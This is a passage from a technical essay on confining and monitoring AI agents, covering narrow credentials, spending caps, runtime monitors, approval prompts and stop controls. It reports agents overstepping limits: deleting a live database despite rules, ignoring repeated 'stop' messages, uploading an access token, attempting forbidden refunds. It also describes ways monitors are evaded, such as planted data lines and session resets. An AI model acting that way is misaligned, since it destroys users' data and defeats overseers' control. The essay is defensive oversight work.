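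Crane and Railway disagree about whether this token could have been restricted. Crane, who had created it to add and remove web domains, writes that Railway did not allow customers to restrict tokens. Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, describes it as a long-lived token with access to everything in the customer's account, the broadest of four kinds of access. Abdelwahab writes that narrower kinds existed, but that the process of creating a token did not make it obvious which to choose. Railway has an interest in defending its product, but it is also best placed to know which kinds of token it issued, and it admits that its design led the customer towards the broad one. Crane and Railway agree that a token meant for domains could delete the live database.

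The agent deleted the volume with the live data and, as far as PocketOS could tell at the time, its backups with a single request. Railway's website delayed such deletions by 48 hours, but the API the agent used carried them out immediately. Crane wrote the post about 30 hours later, when PocketOS was running on a three-month-old backup. Railway then recovered the data and, according to Tom's Hardware, extended the 48-hour delay to the API.

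According to Crane, both Cursor's instructions and the company's own project rules told the agent not to run destructive commands unless a user asked for them. A limit outside the model would not have depended on the agent following those rules. The surest one would have been to run the agent on a separate machine that held only what the staging task needed, where it would not have found the token. If the token had expired an hour after the last domain change, the agent probably could not have used it either.

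A narrower token might not have been enough. The token levels that Abdelwahab lists restrict access to a workspace, a project or an environment. A token limited to staging would have prevented the deletion, but PocketOS presumably needed to manage domains for its live service too. For that, it would have needed a token that could change domains but not delete storage.

### Spending caps and revocation

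Lampson compared one part of confinement to a purchase order, in which the customer fixes the bill in advance and the supplier may refuse the job. A spending cap is similar. If the kitchen-equipment firm's payment service supports such a cap, it can track the total refunded on each order and refuse any refund that would take that total past $200, unless the request comes through the owner's login.

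The trusted base is then the payment service, its stored totals and the owner's login. If the owner logs in through the agent's browser and stays logged in, the cap no longer limits the agent. The agent can also waste money within the cap. Paying forty false claims of $200 each would cost the firm $8,000 without exceeding the limit on any order. A second cap of $1,000 a day would reduce this loss, but honest customers would have to wait after a busy morning. Neither cap prevents the agent from promising a customer $300 by email.

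Revocation withdraws a permission that the agent already has. It works only if the service checks for current permission on each request and the owner knows who holds the credential. Some agents start helper agents to do part of a task, and Chen and colleagues found that these helpers often have the same authority as the agent that started them. Shutting down the main agent may therefore leave a helper running, whereas cancelling the shared credential at the service stops both. Someone has to notice a problem before revoking a credential, but expiry happens automatically, so it covers a login the owner has forgotten, such as one created for the Christmas rush.

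### Can an agent ever gain a right?

Even if the owner has checked every permission today, the agent may be able to acquire new ones. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, studied this question with an access matrix, a table with a row for each subject (a person or program that acts) and a column for each object. Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. A simplified matrix for the firm might look like this:

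| | Mailbox | Customer database | Refund service | Harness settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | own, read, send | own, read, write | own, refund | own, read, write |
| Bookkeeper | read, send | read | refund | none |
| Office agent | read, send | read, write | refund | none |

Commands change the matrix. A command may first check that certain rights are present. It then performs a fixed series of operations, each of which adds or deletes a right, creates or destroys a subject, or creates or destroys an object. For example, a command for sharing a file checks that the person giving access owns the file, then adds "read" to a colleague's cell.

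A matrix is safe for a right if no sequence of commands can add that right to a cell that lacks it. The owner can always grant rights, so Harrison and colleagues suggest removing trusted subjects from the matrix before asking whether it is safe.

They proved that this question is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer it correctly for every system. The proof builds a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer with an endless tape, out of permissions. Each subject represents one cell of the tape and owns the subject that represents the next cell. The symbol in a cell and the machine's current state are both represented by rights that a subject has over itself. A command carries out one step of the computation by deleting some of these rights and adding others. When the machine needs more tape, a command creates a new subject. A particular right appears in the matrix exactly when the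 machine reaches its final state. No algorithm can predict for every Turing machine whether it will reach that state, so no algorithm can decide safety for every matrix.

The question is decidable if each command performs only one operation, because a command then cannot create a subject and give it rights in the same step. Harrison and colleagues considered such systems unrealistic. The question is also decidable if no command can create subjects or objects. With *g* rights, *m* subjects and *n* objects, the matrix has *gmn* yes-or-no entries and at most 2^(*gmn*) possible versions, which a computer can search in principle. The firm's small table, with five rights, three subjects and four objects, allows 2^60 versions, or about a billion billion. Clever methods can often avoid checking them all, but the problem remains very hard in general.

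Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found two errors in the paper. First, its analysis of systems whose commands each perform a single operation ignored deletions. If a program loses a right and then regains it, the system is unsafe by the original definition, and this cannot happen without the deletion. Tripunitara and Li repaired the proof, and safety remains decidable for these systems. The second error was in an argument about whether a right to one particular object could leak. They replaced the argument and showed that the question is undecidable even for a named subject, object and right, so the main result of 1976 stands. Their example of a regained right also matters for revocation, because an agent can regain a right that the owner has withdrawn if a command for adding it is still available.

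An agent that can create accounts, install software and edit its own permissions has the kinds of power that make the general question undecidable. New accounts and newly installed programs are new subjects, and the programs may also bring commands that the analysis did not include. The owner therefore cannot count on a general method for finding out what the agent might eventually be able to do. The theorem does not imply that the agent will gain a dangerous right, and it may still be possible to prove that a particular setup is safe.

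Taking these powers away is much easier. If neither the agent nor anything it can control can create subjects or add rights, the agent's row in the matrix can grow only when a trusted person changes it. The owner can then read that row to see what the agent may do. This requires keeping the harness settings outside the agent's machine, which OpenClaw's default setup does not do.

### The office agent behind these limits

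Suppose the owner puts the office agent in a microVM with no access to the harness settings, keeps its credentials on the host, and allows it to contact only the model provider, the mail service, the customer database and the payment service. The payment service enforces the refund cap. The owner can then keep the promise about refunds, as long as the payment service works correctly and the agent cannot obtain the owner's login.

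The promise about customer data needs more than this. For each incoming email, the harness could give the agent a credential that opens only the sender's record and a mail tool that replies only to the address stored there. If each customer also had a separate memory, the agent would have no other customer's data to reveal. The trusted base would then include the harness and its method of identifying senders. If the harness identifies senders only by the name in the email, a fraudster can pose as a customer, ask the agent to change the stored address, and receive that customer's data at the new one.

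Isolation does little to stop an outsider's words from becoming a standing instruction. The owner can make the instruction files read-only, but the agent must be able to write to its memory, so a false note can still get in there. Stopping the agent is easier, because the owner can switch off the microVM and cancel the credentials without the agent's cooperation, although this doesn't undo what the agent has already done. Isolation also helps the owner keep the promise to show afterwards what happened, because it forces every outside action through a few channels where the host can record it.

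These limits make the agent less useful. It could not fetch a price list from a new supplier's website until somebody added the site to the allow-list, or install a program to open an unusual attachment. With access to only one customer's record at a time, it would not notice that five customers had reported the same broken kettle. Short-lived credentials are also awkward for an agent that works day and night, because it stops working overnight if the owner has to renew them by hand. The host can renew them automatically, but then they protect the firm only once somebody turns the renewal off.

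## Rules checked before each tool call

Isolation and narrow credentials limit which tools the office agent can use, but not how it combines them. The agent is allowed to look up orders and send email, but it should not email one customer's order to another. To restrict such combinations, the owner can put a monitor between the model and the tools. The monitor is software that checks each proposed action and can block it.

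The owner could instead write the rules into the model's instructions, but the harness can drop them, as it apparently did with Yue's inbox. To prevent this, *Ghost in the Context* (2026) proposes keeping each rule as a structured record of who may do what to which object under which condition, so that a deterministic monitor can check it when the agent acts.

### How a monitor decides

A monitor keeps its own record of what has happened so far, called the policy state. When the model proposes a call, the monitor uses the call and the policy state to decide whether to allow or block it, and updates the state. If *q* is the policy state and *a* is the proposed call, the monitor is a function δ, where δ(*q*, *a*) is the updated state *q*′ if the monitor allows the call and is undefined if it blocks the call.

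For the refund limit, the policy state is the running total for each order. After allowing a $150 refund on order 5121, the monitor blocks a second, identical call. A rule based only on the current call cannot distinguish the two. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) makes the same distinction between a cap on each transfer and a budget, and notes that two existing agent tools, AGT and Omnigent, already check cumulative spending.

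### "No Send after FileRead"

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) analysed monitors that watch a program's steps and stop it when its next step would break a rule. Such a monitor can be written as a security automaton, a set of states and the permitted moves between them. If the automaton has no move for the next step, the monitor stops the program.

In Schneider's best-known example, a program may not send any message after it has read a file. The automaton needs two states, "no file read" and "file read". The owner could apply this rule to the office agent by counting a lookup in the customer database as FileRead and an email as Send.

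| Step | Proposed call | State before | Decision | State after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open the message about the broken kettle | No file read | Allow | No file read |
| 2 | Email the customer that the complaint has arrived | No file read | Allow | No file read |
| 3 | Look up order 5121 | No file read | Allow | File read |
| 4 | Refund $60 | File read | Allow | File read |
| 5 | Email the customer that the money is on its way | File read | Stop | None |

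The monitor applied the rule correctly and blocked a harmless email. It would also have blocked an email containing another customer's address. It cannot distinguish the two because its states record only that a lookup took place.

The result also depends on what counts as Send. If the refund tool has a message field that the customer can read, step 4 can also send data, and the monitor allowed it. Schneider warns that a system may have many ways to send a message, some well hidden, and that the rule means what its author intended only if the definition of Send covers them all.

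### What watching and halting can enforce

Schneider proved that monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties, which are rules where every violation occurs at some finite point in the trace. The monitor's decision can depend only on the steps already taken in a single trace. It has to reject a bad trace after finitely many steps, and once it has stopped the program, no later step can make the trace acceptable.

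The promise about customer data is partly a rule about information flow, and such rules are not safety properties. Suppose Harbour Café asks whether eight mixers are available, and the agent answers yes or no. If the answer depends on whether a hotel has cancelled its order, it reveals something about the hotel. Each possible trace pairs the hotel's decision with the agent's answer. If all four pairs occur equally often, the answer reveals nothing, but if only "cancelled, yes" and "not cancelled, no" can occur, it reveals the hotel's decision.

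Both pairs also belong to the harmless set of four. A monitor judges each trace separately, so it cannot accept a pair as part of one set and reject it as part of another. Whether a "yes" leaks anything depends on what the agent would have written if the hotel had decided otherwise, which is not in the trace. A monitor can still prevent the leak by enforcing a stricter rule that is a safety property, such as "No Send after FileRead", but this also blocks harmless emails.

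Rules about waiting need similar care, because they are safety properties only if they set a limit. "Every customer eventually gets an answer" is not a safety property, because however long a customer has waited, the answer could still come. Adding "within three days" makes it one, since a violation is visible as soon as the third day ends. A monitor still cannot enforce the three-day rule, because it can only stop the agent, and the three days will pass anyway. If the limit is 50 of the agent's own steps instead, the monitor can prevent a violation by stopping the agent at step 50, although the customer still has no answer.

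Safety properties are easy to combine. If the owner runs several halting monitors, a call goes through only when all of them allow it, so together they enforce all the rules. A new monitor only removes traces, so it never breaks a rule that another one enforces, and the owner can write the refund limit and the email rule separately. But the combined rules can be too strict to be useful. If one rule requires the agent to look up the order and then email the customer the result before closing a case, and another forbids email after a lookup, the agent can never close a case.

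### Monitors that hold actions back

*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies edit automata, which are monitors that can halt a program, suppress its actions, or insert new ones. The paper requires such a monitor to be sound, so that the actions that reach the outside world obey the rule, and transparent, so that it does not change the meaning of a sequence of actions that already obeyed the rule.

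Suppose the owner wants a written reason in the customer record for every refund, which the agent may add before or after the refund. This requirement is not a safety property, because a refund without a reason becomes acceptable once the agent adds one. An edit automaton can hold the refund back, return a success message to the agent, and release the refund together with the reason. It must also hold back anything else the agent does in the meantime. If the agent never writes a reason, the automaton never releases the refund.

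Ligatti and colleagues proved that this method works for every reasonable rule in a class they call infinite renewal properties. An endless trace obeys such a rule exactly when it keeps reaching points where the trace so far obeys the rule. The rule "the agent eventually closes every complaint it opens" is not in this class, because a busy office may always have at least one complaint open. A monitor waiting for a moment with none open would then hold everything back forever.

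The method also works only for actions that the monitor can fake. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, see what the program does with it, and then decide that the email should not have been sent. The office agent often needs real answers from outside, such as a confirmation number from the payment service, so the monitor has to decide on those calls immediately. Monitors that insert actions are also harder to combine, since one may insert an action that another forbids.

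Changes to files are much easier to hold back. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for coding agents that runs each shell command on a disposable layer over the file system and records which files and network addresses the command tries to use. The monitor holds network requests at a local proxy. It commits the file changes and forwards the requests only if its rules permit everything the command has done so far. This also helps when the text of a command doesn't show what it will do, such as when it starts a long script.

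### Actions that a monitor can only observe

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) explains more exactly why the three-day deadline fails. It divides actions into those the monitor can prevent and those it can only observe, such as a tick of the clock. The monitor can enforce a rule only if every violation comes from an action it can prevent.

In one of their examples, nobody may log in for three time units after a failed attempt. The monitor cannot prevent the failed attempt or speed up the clock, but it can observe both and block logins until enough time has passed. In the other example, the system must deliver within three time units of a request. The violation occurs when the clock ticks past the deadline, so the monitor can detect it but not prevent it.

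The owner can apply the same test to the office agent's rules. A monitor can enforce "No change of address for three days after a failed identity check" because the agent has to call a tool to change the address. It cannot enforce "Answer every complaint within three days", although it could alert an employee after two days. The monitor also can only observe the owner withdrawing a permission, but it can then block every later call that relies on that permission.

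### Policy state that outlasts the session

In Schneider's construction, each new program gets a new automaton in its initial state. If the harness treats every session as a new program, the office agent's monitor resets to "no file read" at the start of each session. The agent can then look up an address at 10:00, save it to memory, and email it to a stranger in a new session at 10:30 without breaking the rule. Similarly, the rule "never more than $200 per order" would limit spending on an order only within a single session.

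Some published designs keep their policy state for only one session. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) describes a monitor that adds up the sensitivity of the data an agent has accessed, so restrictions can tighten during a session but never loosen. Ding and colleagues cite a similar method that derives a session's limits from the user's stated intent. These designs suit agents that reset after each session, because the agent loses the data when the restrictions end. A persistent agent can carry the data into the next session without the restrictions.

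The monitor must track which stored items contain sensitive data. Saving and reloading the old policy state is not enough, because if the office agent's automaton stayed in "file read" permanently, the agent could never send another email after its first lookup.

Tether does this for files by giving each one a label, such as "public" or "sensitive". A copy takes the label of its source. When the agent reads a sensitive file, its working context becomes sensitive, and so does any file it writes from that context. In an example by Sistla and colleagues, an agent uploads a public report, copies a confidential inventory into it, and tries to upload it again. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second, although the two commands are identical.

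Tether cannot observe how a program uses the data it reads, so if a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second as containing data from the first. This causes some false alarms but avoids missing a flow between files it tracks.

The harness could label the office agent's notes the same way. A note written after a lookup would carry the customer's label, and a later session would become sensitive only if it read that note. If each customer had a separate label, the monitor could allow an email only if its recipient is the customer whose data the session has read. The harness would have to store these labels where the agent cannot edit them.

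Schneider states the general condition that the program must not be able to write to the monitor's state or take a relevant step that the monitor does not detect. The monitor's trusted base therefore includes more than its rules. For Tether, it also includes the operating system's kernel, the software that records a command's effects, the network proxy, the code that translates those effects into actions such as "copy", and the tools that check and run the rules.

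### What current rule languages can express

In AgentSpec (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. The trigger can be a proposed action, a change in the environment or the end of a task. The check is a list of conditions that the developer programs. In the paper's example, the trigger is a proposed bank transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a family member, and the response is to ask the user. A rule can also stop the action, replace it with another, or have a model re-examine the plan.

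The AgentSpec paper reports that the system prevented more than 90% of unsafe code executions in tests. When OpenAI's o1 language model wrote the rules for household robots, 96% of the alarms were correct, but the rules missed 29% of the hazards. Developers can make a rule's conditions as complex as they like, but if a condition depends on an earlier event, such as one from last week, they have to write the code that records it.

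Progent's rules allow or forbid a tool call based on the values in it. For example, a rule can allow refunds of at most $200. The rules can also specify what should happen instead of a blocked call. The prompts in *Progent* (2025) also have a model adjust the restrictions during a task, based on what the tools return. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that this may loosen the restrictions if a tool result contains hostile instructions. Progent's guarantee also depends on the rules being correct and complete, and people make mistakes when they write rules by hand.

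*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, which adds rules about the order of events. These take the form "before A, B must have happened" or "after A, B must happen". Other rules set a condition that every call, or at least one, must meet. Rules can also refer to earlier results and the current contents of a database. For example, a rule can require that before an agent opens an order, it has identified the customer and the customer owns that order. Agent-C translates the rules and the trace into logical formulas. An automatic solver then checks whether the trace, with the proposed call added, could still be continued in a way that satisfies every rule. If not, the model has to propose something else.

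Schneider's limit applies to the "after" rules. Agent-C cannot block a call just because a required later step hasn't happened, since it still might. If the agent tries to finish without completing a required step, Agent-C records that the run ended in error. A persistent agent has no natural end, so the owner would have to set a deadline for each required step.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, and on 34 hostile tasks, in which the customer tried to get the agent to break the rules. With Agent-C, every model followed the rules in every run. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model in 2025, completed the harmful action in 29% of the hostile retail tasks. In one run it tried to refund a credit card purchase to the customer's PayPal account, which its instructions expressly forbade.

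The perfect score is roughly as expected, because the test measured obedience to the rules that Agent-C enforces. More surprisingly, the agents also completed more of their ordinary tasks without breaking a rule. On the retail tasks, the rate rose from 76.5% to 80.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 25.5% to 53.3% for Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model. Qwen3-32B reached 37.4% with AgentSpec, but Kamath and colleagues wrote the AgentSpec rules themselves, and AgentSpec's developers might have written better ones.

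### Changes between the check and the action

Agent-C assumes that no other process changes the database while it checks a call, which is rarely true in an office. Suppose the agent's half-hourly session and a chat with an employee run at the same time, and each proposes a $150 refund on order 5121. Each check finds a refund total of $0 and allows the call, so the customer receives $300. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* calls this stale authorization. To prevent it, the monitor has to treat the check, the refund and the update of the total as one indivisible operation.

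A common safeguard is to number the versions of a record and block an action if the version has changed since the agent read it. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested how often this blocks actions that are still safe. They changed a database just before an agent's action took effect. Some changes, such as a failed validation, made the action unsafe, while others, such as an updated audit number, were harmless.

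The version check stopped all the unsafe actions, but it also blocked the agent after 80% of the harmless changes. This figure depends on the mix of changes the researchers chose. Checking only the conditions that matter, in the same database operation as the agent's change, stopped the same unsafe actions and blocked none of the safe ones. In the office, such a check would let a refund through after an employee corrected the customer's phone number, but not after the employee had refunded the order.

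The second method works only for conditions that have been written down. Zheng and colleagues tried five hazards that their conditions did not cover, such as an expired approval, and the method missed all five every time. They then added the missing condition for one hazard, the deletion of a file that another record had just started to use. The new condition worked when the other record was already complete, but failed in all 100 trials in which the two operations overlapped. The deletion became safe only when the two operations had to run one at a time.

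The version number must also come from the harness. When the check used the version number the model had written in its proposal, 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe change, because some models wrote a wrong number that happened to match the new version. No decisions led to an unsafe change when the check used the number the harness had recorded.

The information in a refusal message affects what the agent does next. Agents that were told only that the version had changed, and saw a possibly outdated copy of the record, retried the unsafe action in 48% of cases. When the message included the current state and the condition that had failed, they retried it in 1.6%. The monitor blocks these retries either way, but fewer retries mean fewer chances for an unsafe action to get through a gap in the rules.

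### False alarms

A monitor that blocks too much causes a different problem, because employees have to deal with the blocked calls or will switch the monitor off. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) measured false alarms by replaying recorded runs through a formal monitor. The paper's five general rules required prior approval for deleting something, removing a protection, moving money, sending data out or changing a setting.

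In recorded GPT-4o runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents, at least one rule fired in 70.1% of the 1,931 successful attacks. At least one rule also fired in 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%). At that rate, the firm would get about twelve false alarms a day if each of its forty daily emails led to one run. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that such rules can select runs for a person to review but should not block calls automatically.

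The result is better evidence about the recordings than about formal rules in general. None of the AgentDojo runs contained an approval, because the user speaks only once, at the start. The monitor therefore flagged every transfer or deletion, as a keyword search would have. The test also replayed finished runs, so it could not show how an agent would respond to a block.

More specific rules did better. When a rule fired only on transfers to a payee who had not appeared in earlier account data, false alarms in the banking tasks fell from 44% to 24%, while the share of attacks caught fell from 79% to 70%. At first, an attacker could make a payee look familiar by planting a single line formatted like account data, which defeated the rule in 94% of the runs it had flagged. Kekatos and colleagues then changed the rule to accept a payee only if the name came back from a lookup that the agent itself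 had made. The planted line no longer worked, and the rule caught as many attacks as before with no additional false alarms.

Tether, which tracks the data itself, raised false alarms in 2.3% and 5.0% of harmless runs on two benchmarks of coding tasks, and blocked every attack within its scope. These tasks differ too much from AgentDojo's for a direct comparison. At the office, a 5% rate would still mean about two false alarms a day. Sistla and colleagues left some attacks out of scope, including those that pass through database queries or background programs, whose effects Tether cannot follow in detail. Tether can block such interactions entirely, but the office agent needs its database for almost everything it does.

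### The form of a call and its meaning

A customer asks whether a kettle with a cracked base is safe to use, and the agent emails back that it is. Every rule in this section allows the email because it goes to the right person, contains nobody else's data and comes with no refund. The monitor checks only the form of the call, so it can't detect that the advice is dangerous.

This gap affects a substantial share of known failures. Kekatos and colleagues found that about 29% of the 483 recorded attacks in STAC were harmful because of the content of a text. Most of the harm in R-Judge, another collection, is of this kind, and their five rules fired on 24% of its unsafe records and 16% of its safe ones. Sistla and colleagues exclude such cases from Tether's guarantee and argue that no formal monitor could prevent them without making the agent much less useful.

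Forbidding certain phrases, such as "safe to use", would not fully close the gap, because a finite list catches only what is on it and the agent can write "you can keep using it" instead. Lists of forbidden actions have the same weakness. In 136 of the 483 STAC attacks, the final step was an action, such as a calendar change, that none of the five rules covered.

If a list of permitted actions is incomplete, the monitor blocks whatever the list's author did not think of, which is the safer error. This works well for tools, recipients and amounts, which the owner can list or limit, but a list of permitted sentences would reduce the agent to fixed replies. Without such a list, a person or another model has to read the email about the kettle and judge whether it is true, and either can be wrong.

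## Approval by people or models, and stopping a running agent

A person or model that judges the agent's proposed actions will let some harmful ones through (misses) and hold up some harmless ones (false alarms). The owner needs to know how often each happens and have a way to stop the agent when a missed action starts to do damage.

### What the person sees

Many approval prompts give people too little information to judge an action. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line, and some show only the question "Allow this action?". *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt contained too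 little information, as with a request to run `python3 setup.py` that didn't show what the script does.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit of better approval prompts in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. In the paper's main example, the user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor, and the agent asks to send a file it built from the raw invoices. The request looks harmless because the tool and the recipient are both permitted.

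Volunteers who saw only a short description approved 55% of the forbidden requests. Those who saw the exact values in the tool call approved 43%, and those who also saw the user's restriction and a full log approved 33%. The rate was 24% when the interface also linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect in a sentence or two. With 20 people per version, the last improvement could be due to chance, but the overall trend is clear. The best version raised the median decision time from 16 to 33 seconds, and its users approved 86% of harmless requests instead of 92%.

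### Why people stop looking

Users of Anthropic's coding agent accept 93% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), gives 97%. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so these figures do not prove that users are careless. They also do not show that users trust the agent, because repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners.

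An experiment commissioned by Anthropic provides better evidence. While 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, the experiment changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was promoting an alternative to manual approval, and the testers had none of their own work at risk. The low stakes could explain the low refusal rate overall, but they do not by themselves explain why it was lower later in the session.

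If the office agent asked for approval of each of its forty daily emails, the employee answering would soon be in the same position. The owner should save these requests for a few actions that matter. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* suggests choosing them by the stakes, whether the action is reversible, and what the agent can do. It classes sent messages and financial transactions as irreversible.

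Another option is to ask users to approve whole plans. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, which suggests they read plans more carefully. But they may reject many of them as a matter of taste, so the figure does not show that users would notice a dangerous plan.

### Screening by a model

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow each action. Reading files and editing the project skip this check. For anything else, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which could lead it to a bad decision, or the results of earlier calls. A fast first stage allows or blocks the action, leaning towards blocking. If it blocks the action, a second stage reasons through the case and decides.

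After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness brings in a person, or ends the process if the agent is running unattended.

Anthropic lists some of the internal incidents that the classifier is meant to prevent. Agents deleted branches of shared code after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to make changes to a live database. Anthropic attributes each incident to an overeager model that was trying to help but went beyond what the user intended.

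The classifier had a false-alarm rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data and 17% of 52 real overeager actions. Because 52 is a small sample, the true miss rate for overeager actions could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The first stage alone would have missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions but blocked 8.5% of harmless calls.

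In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. One user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the code's history.

In the later experiment, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. It allowed the other 116, and testers refused only 6 of those. They would have refused about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

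### From a miss rate to a number of accidents

If an agent attempts *n* risky actions and the classifier misses each with probability *m*, the expected number that get through is *nm*. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − (1 − *m*)^*n* if the misses are independent.

Suppose the office agent makes 10,000 checked calls a year, of which 20 are risky. At a 17% miss rate, the classifier lets through an average of 3.4 risky calls a year, and the chance that at least one gets through is 98%. At the 11% miss rate from the later experiment, the average is 2.2 and the chance is 90%. The classifier also blocks about 40 harmless calls (0.4% of 9,980), more than twice as many as the 17 or so risky ones it stops.

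The owner does not know *n* in advance but can estimate it. If an employee reviews a year's blocks and finds that 17 were justified, *n* is about 17/0.83, or 20. The owner can reduce *n* by giving the agent fewer permissions. Halving *n* halves the expected number of accidents, even if the classifier does not improve.

The estimate is rough. The classifier's misses may not be independent, because an agent that repeats a mistake the classifier does not recognize will get through every time. Anthropic also measured its rates on coding work, so they are weak evidence of how well a model would judge advice on cracked kettles.

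### How approvals go out of date

An approval can remain in effect after the task it was meant for is finished. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users have either turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. If an employee clicks a similar button while an agent is refunding a customer, the agent may still rely on that approval months later to refund other customers without the employee's knowledge.

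The facts can also change while a request waits for an answer. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* calls the result a stale approval. In its example, a team has spent 9 of its 10 credits for the day, and one agent asks a person for permission to spend another. Before the person answers, a second agent spends the last credit. If the system acts on the approval without checking the total again, the team will have spent 11 credits.

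*Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) produced a similar failure with live models. One session read a file and queued a change to it for approval. A second session then saved a newer version, and when the first session's approval took effect, the old change overwrote that version. The software had rechecked who was asking, which file the change affected and whether the permission was still current, but not whether the file had changed.

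How long an approval stays valid depends on the setting. *Approved Too Late* (2026) replayed decisions in five simulated systems after the same fixed delay, and between 5.3% and 48.4% of them came out differently. An approval to refund a kettle may stay valid all day, but one to promise a customer the last eight mixers in stock could be wrong within minutes.

Expiry limits this risk. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals advanced*, requests to run a command expire after 30 minutes by default, and the harness then treats them as refused. If an agent works at night, most of its requests expire before anyone reads them.

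A second remedy is to bind each approval to exact parameters. OpenClaw ties it to the exact command, working folder and environment settings. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, the harness also refuses to run a script if its file has changed since the approval, although it cannot identify every file a program might load. The design in *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) also makes each approval valid only once, so a retry cannot reuse it. For the office agent, such an approval might read "refund $250 on order 5121, once, if nobody has refunded anything on it yet".

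As with a monitor's checks, the payment service has to test that last condition as part of the refund itself. Where a service cannot do this, *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (2026) recommends blocking irreversible actions. The harness could instead reserve the $250 from the day's refund budget while the request waits, but it might then refuse other customers' refunds to hold money that goes unspent.

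All these remedies make people answer more requests, and answering many requests wore down the testers' attention. The owner can therefore use strict approvals for only a small number of actions.

### Halting the agent without its help

A screenshot published by Willison shows that Summer Yue's agent kept deleting emails after she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". OpenClaw now aborts the current task when a user sends any phrase from a set list as a separate message, and the list includes all three of Yue's. A frightened employee may type something else, so the owner should also have a stop control that does not depend on wording.

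A stop command that is only more text for the model to read works only if the model complies. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, argues that a stop must rely on controls the agent cannot alter, such as closing an account, revoking a credential or cutting a connection. The control must also check who is using it. Perez recounts a case from *Agents of Chaos* in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had adopted the owner's display name.

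Built-in stop functions can also stop less than an operator expects. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six frameworks (toolkits for building agents). Five can pause for approval before an action, but in all five the pause did not hold back another action due in the same step, so an employee could click "reject" after that other action had already happened. This occurred in 215 of 1,200 runs with live models on tasks chosen to provoke it. It is probably rarer in ordinary use, because the models usually made changes one at a time on an independent customer-service benchmark.

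In all five Python frameworks, a tool running in a separate thread could also complete its action after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. Khan's remedy is a small program outside the framework that holds each action until a decision arrives. When the same 1,200 runs went through this program, it released no actions during a pause. The remedy works only if the agent cannot act except through that program.

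### Work that continues after the agent has stopped

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe an operator who cancels a task, revokes its login and sees its process exit. The task had already put a message in another service's queue, and a remote worker can still pick the message up and carry out the action. For the office agent, a complete stop has several parts:

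| Step | What it prevents | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Halt the model | New decisions in this session | The payment service completes a refund it has already received |
| Cancel scheduled jobs | New sessions | The mail service sends emails the agent scheduled for tomorrow |
| Stop helper agents | Further work on tasks the agent passed on | A helper finishes its current action before the order arrives |
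| Withdraw approval requests | An employee approving an action after the stop | Actions that somebody approved earlier finish |
| Revoke credentials | New requests to the firm's services | Services carry out requests they have already accepted |

In OpenClaw, stopping a run also stops the helper agents it started, but not unrelated runs. Unless the owner also disables the half-hourly mail check, it will start the agent again within 30 minutes.

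Developers find it hard to make a running agent stop completely. The checklist in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) requires that no new tool call or request start after a stop. Joshi's own harness passed a test of this rule but failed another part of the same checklist item.

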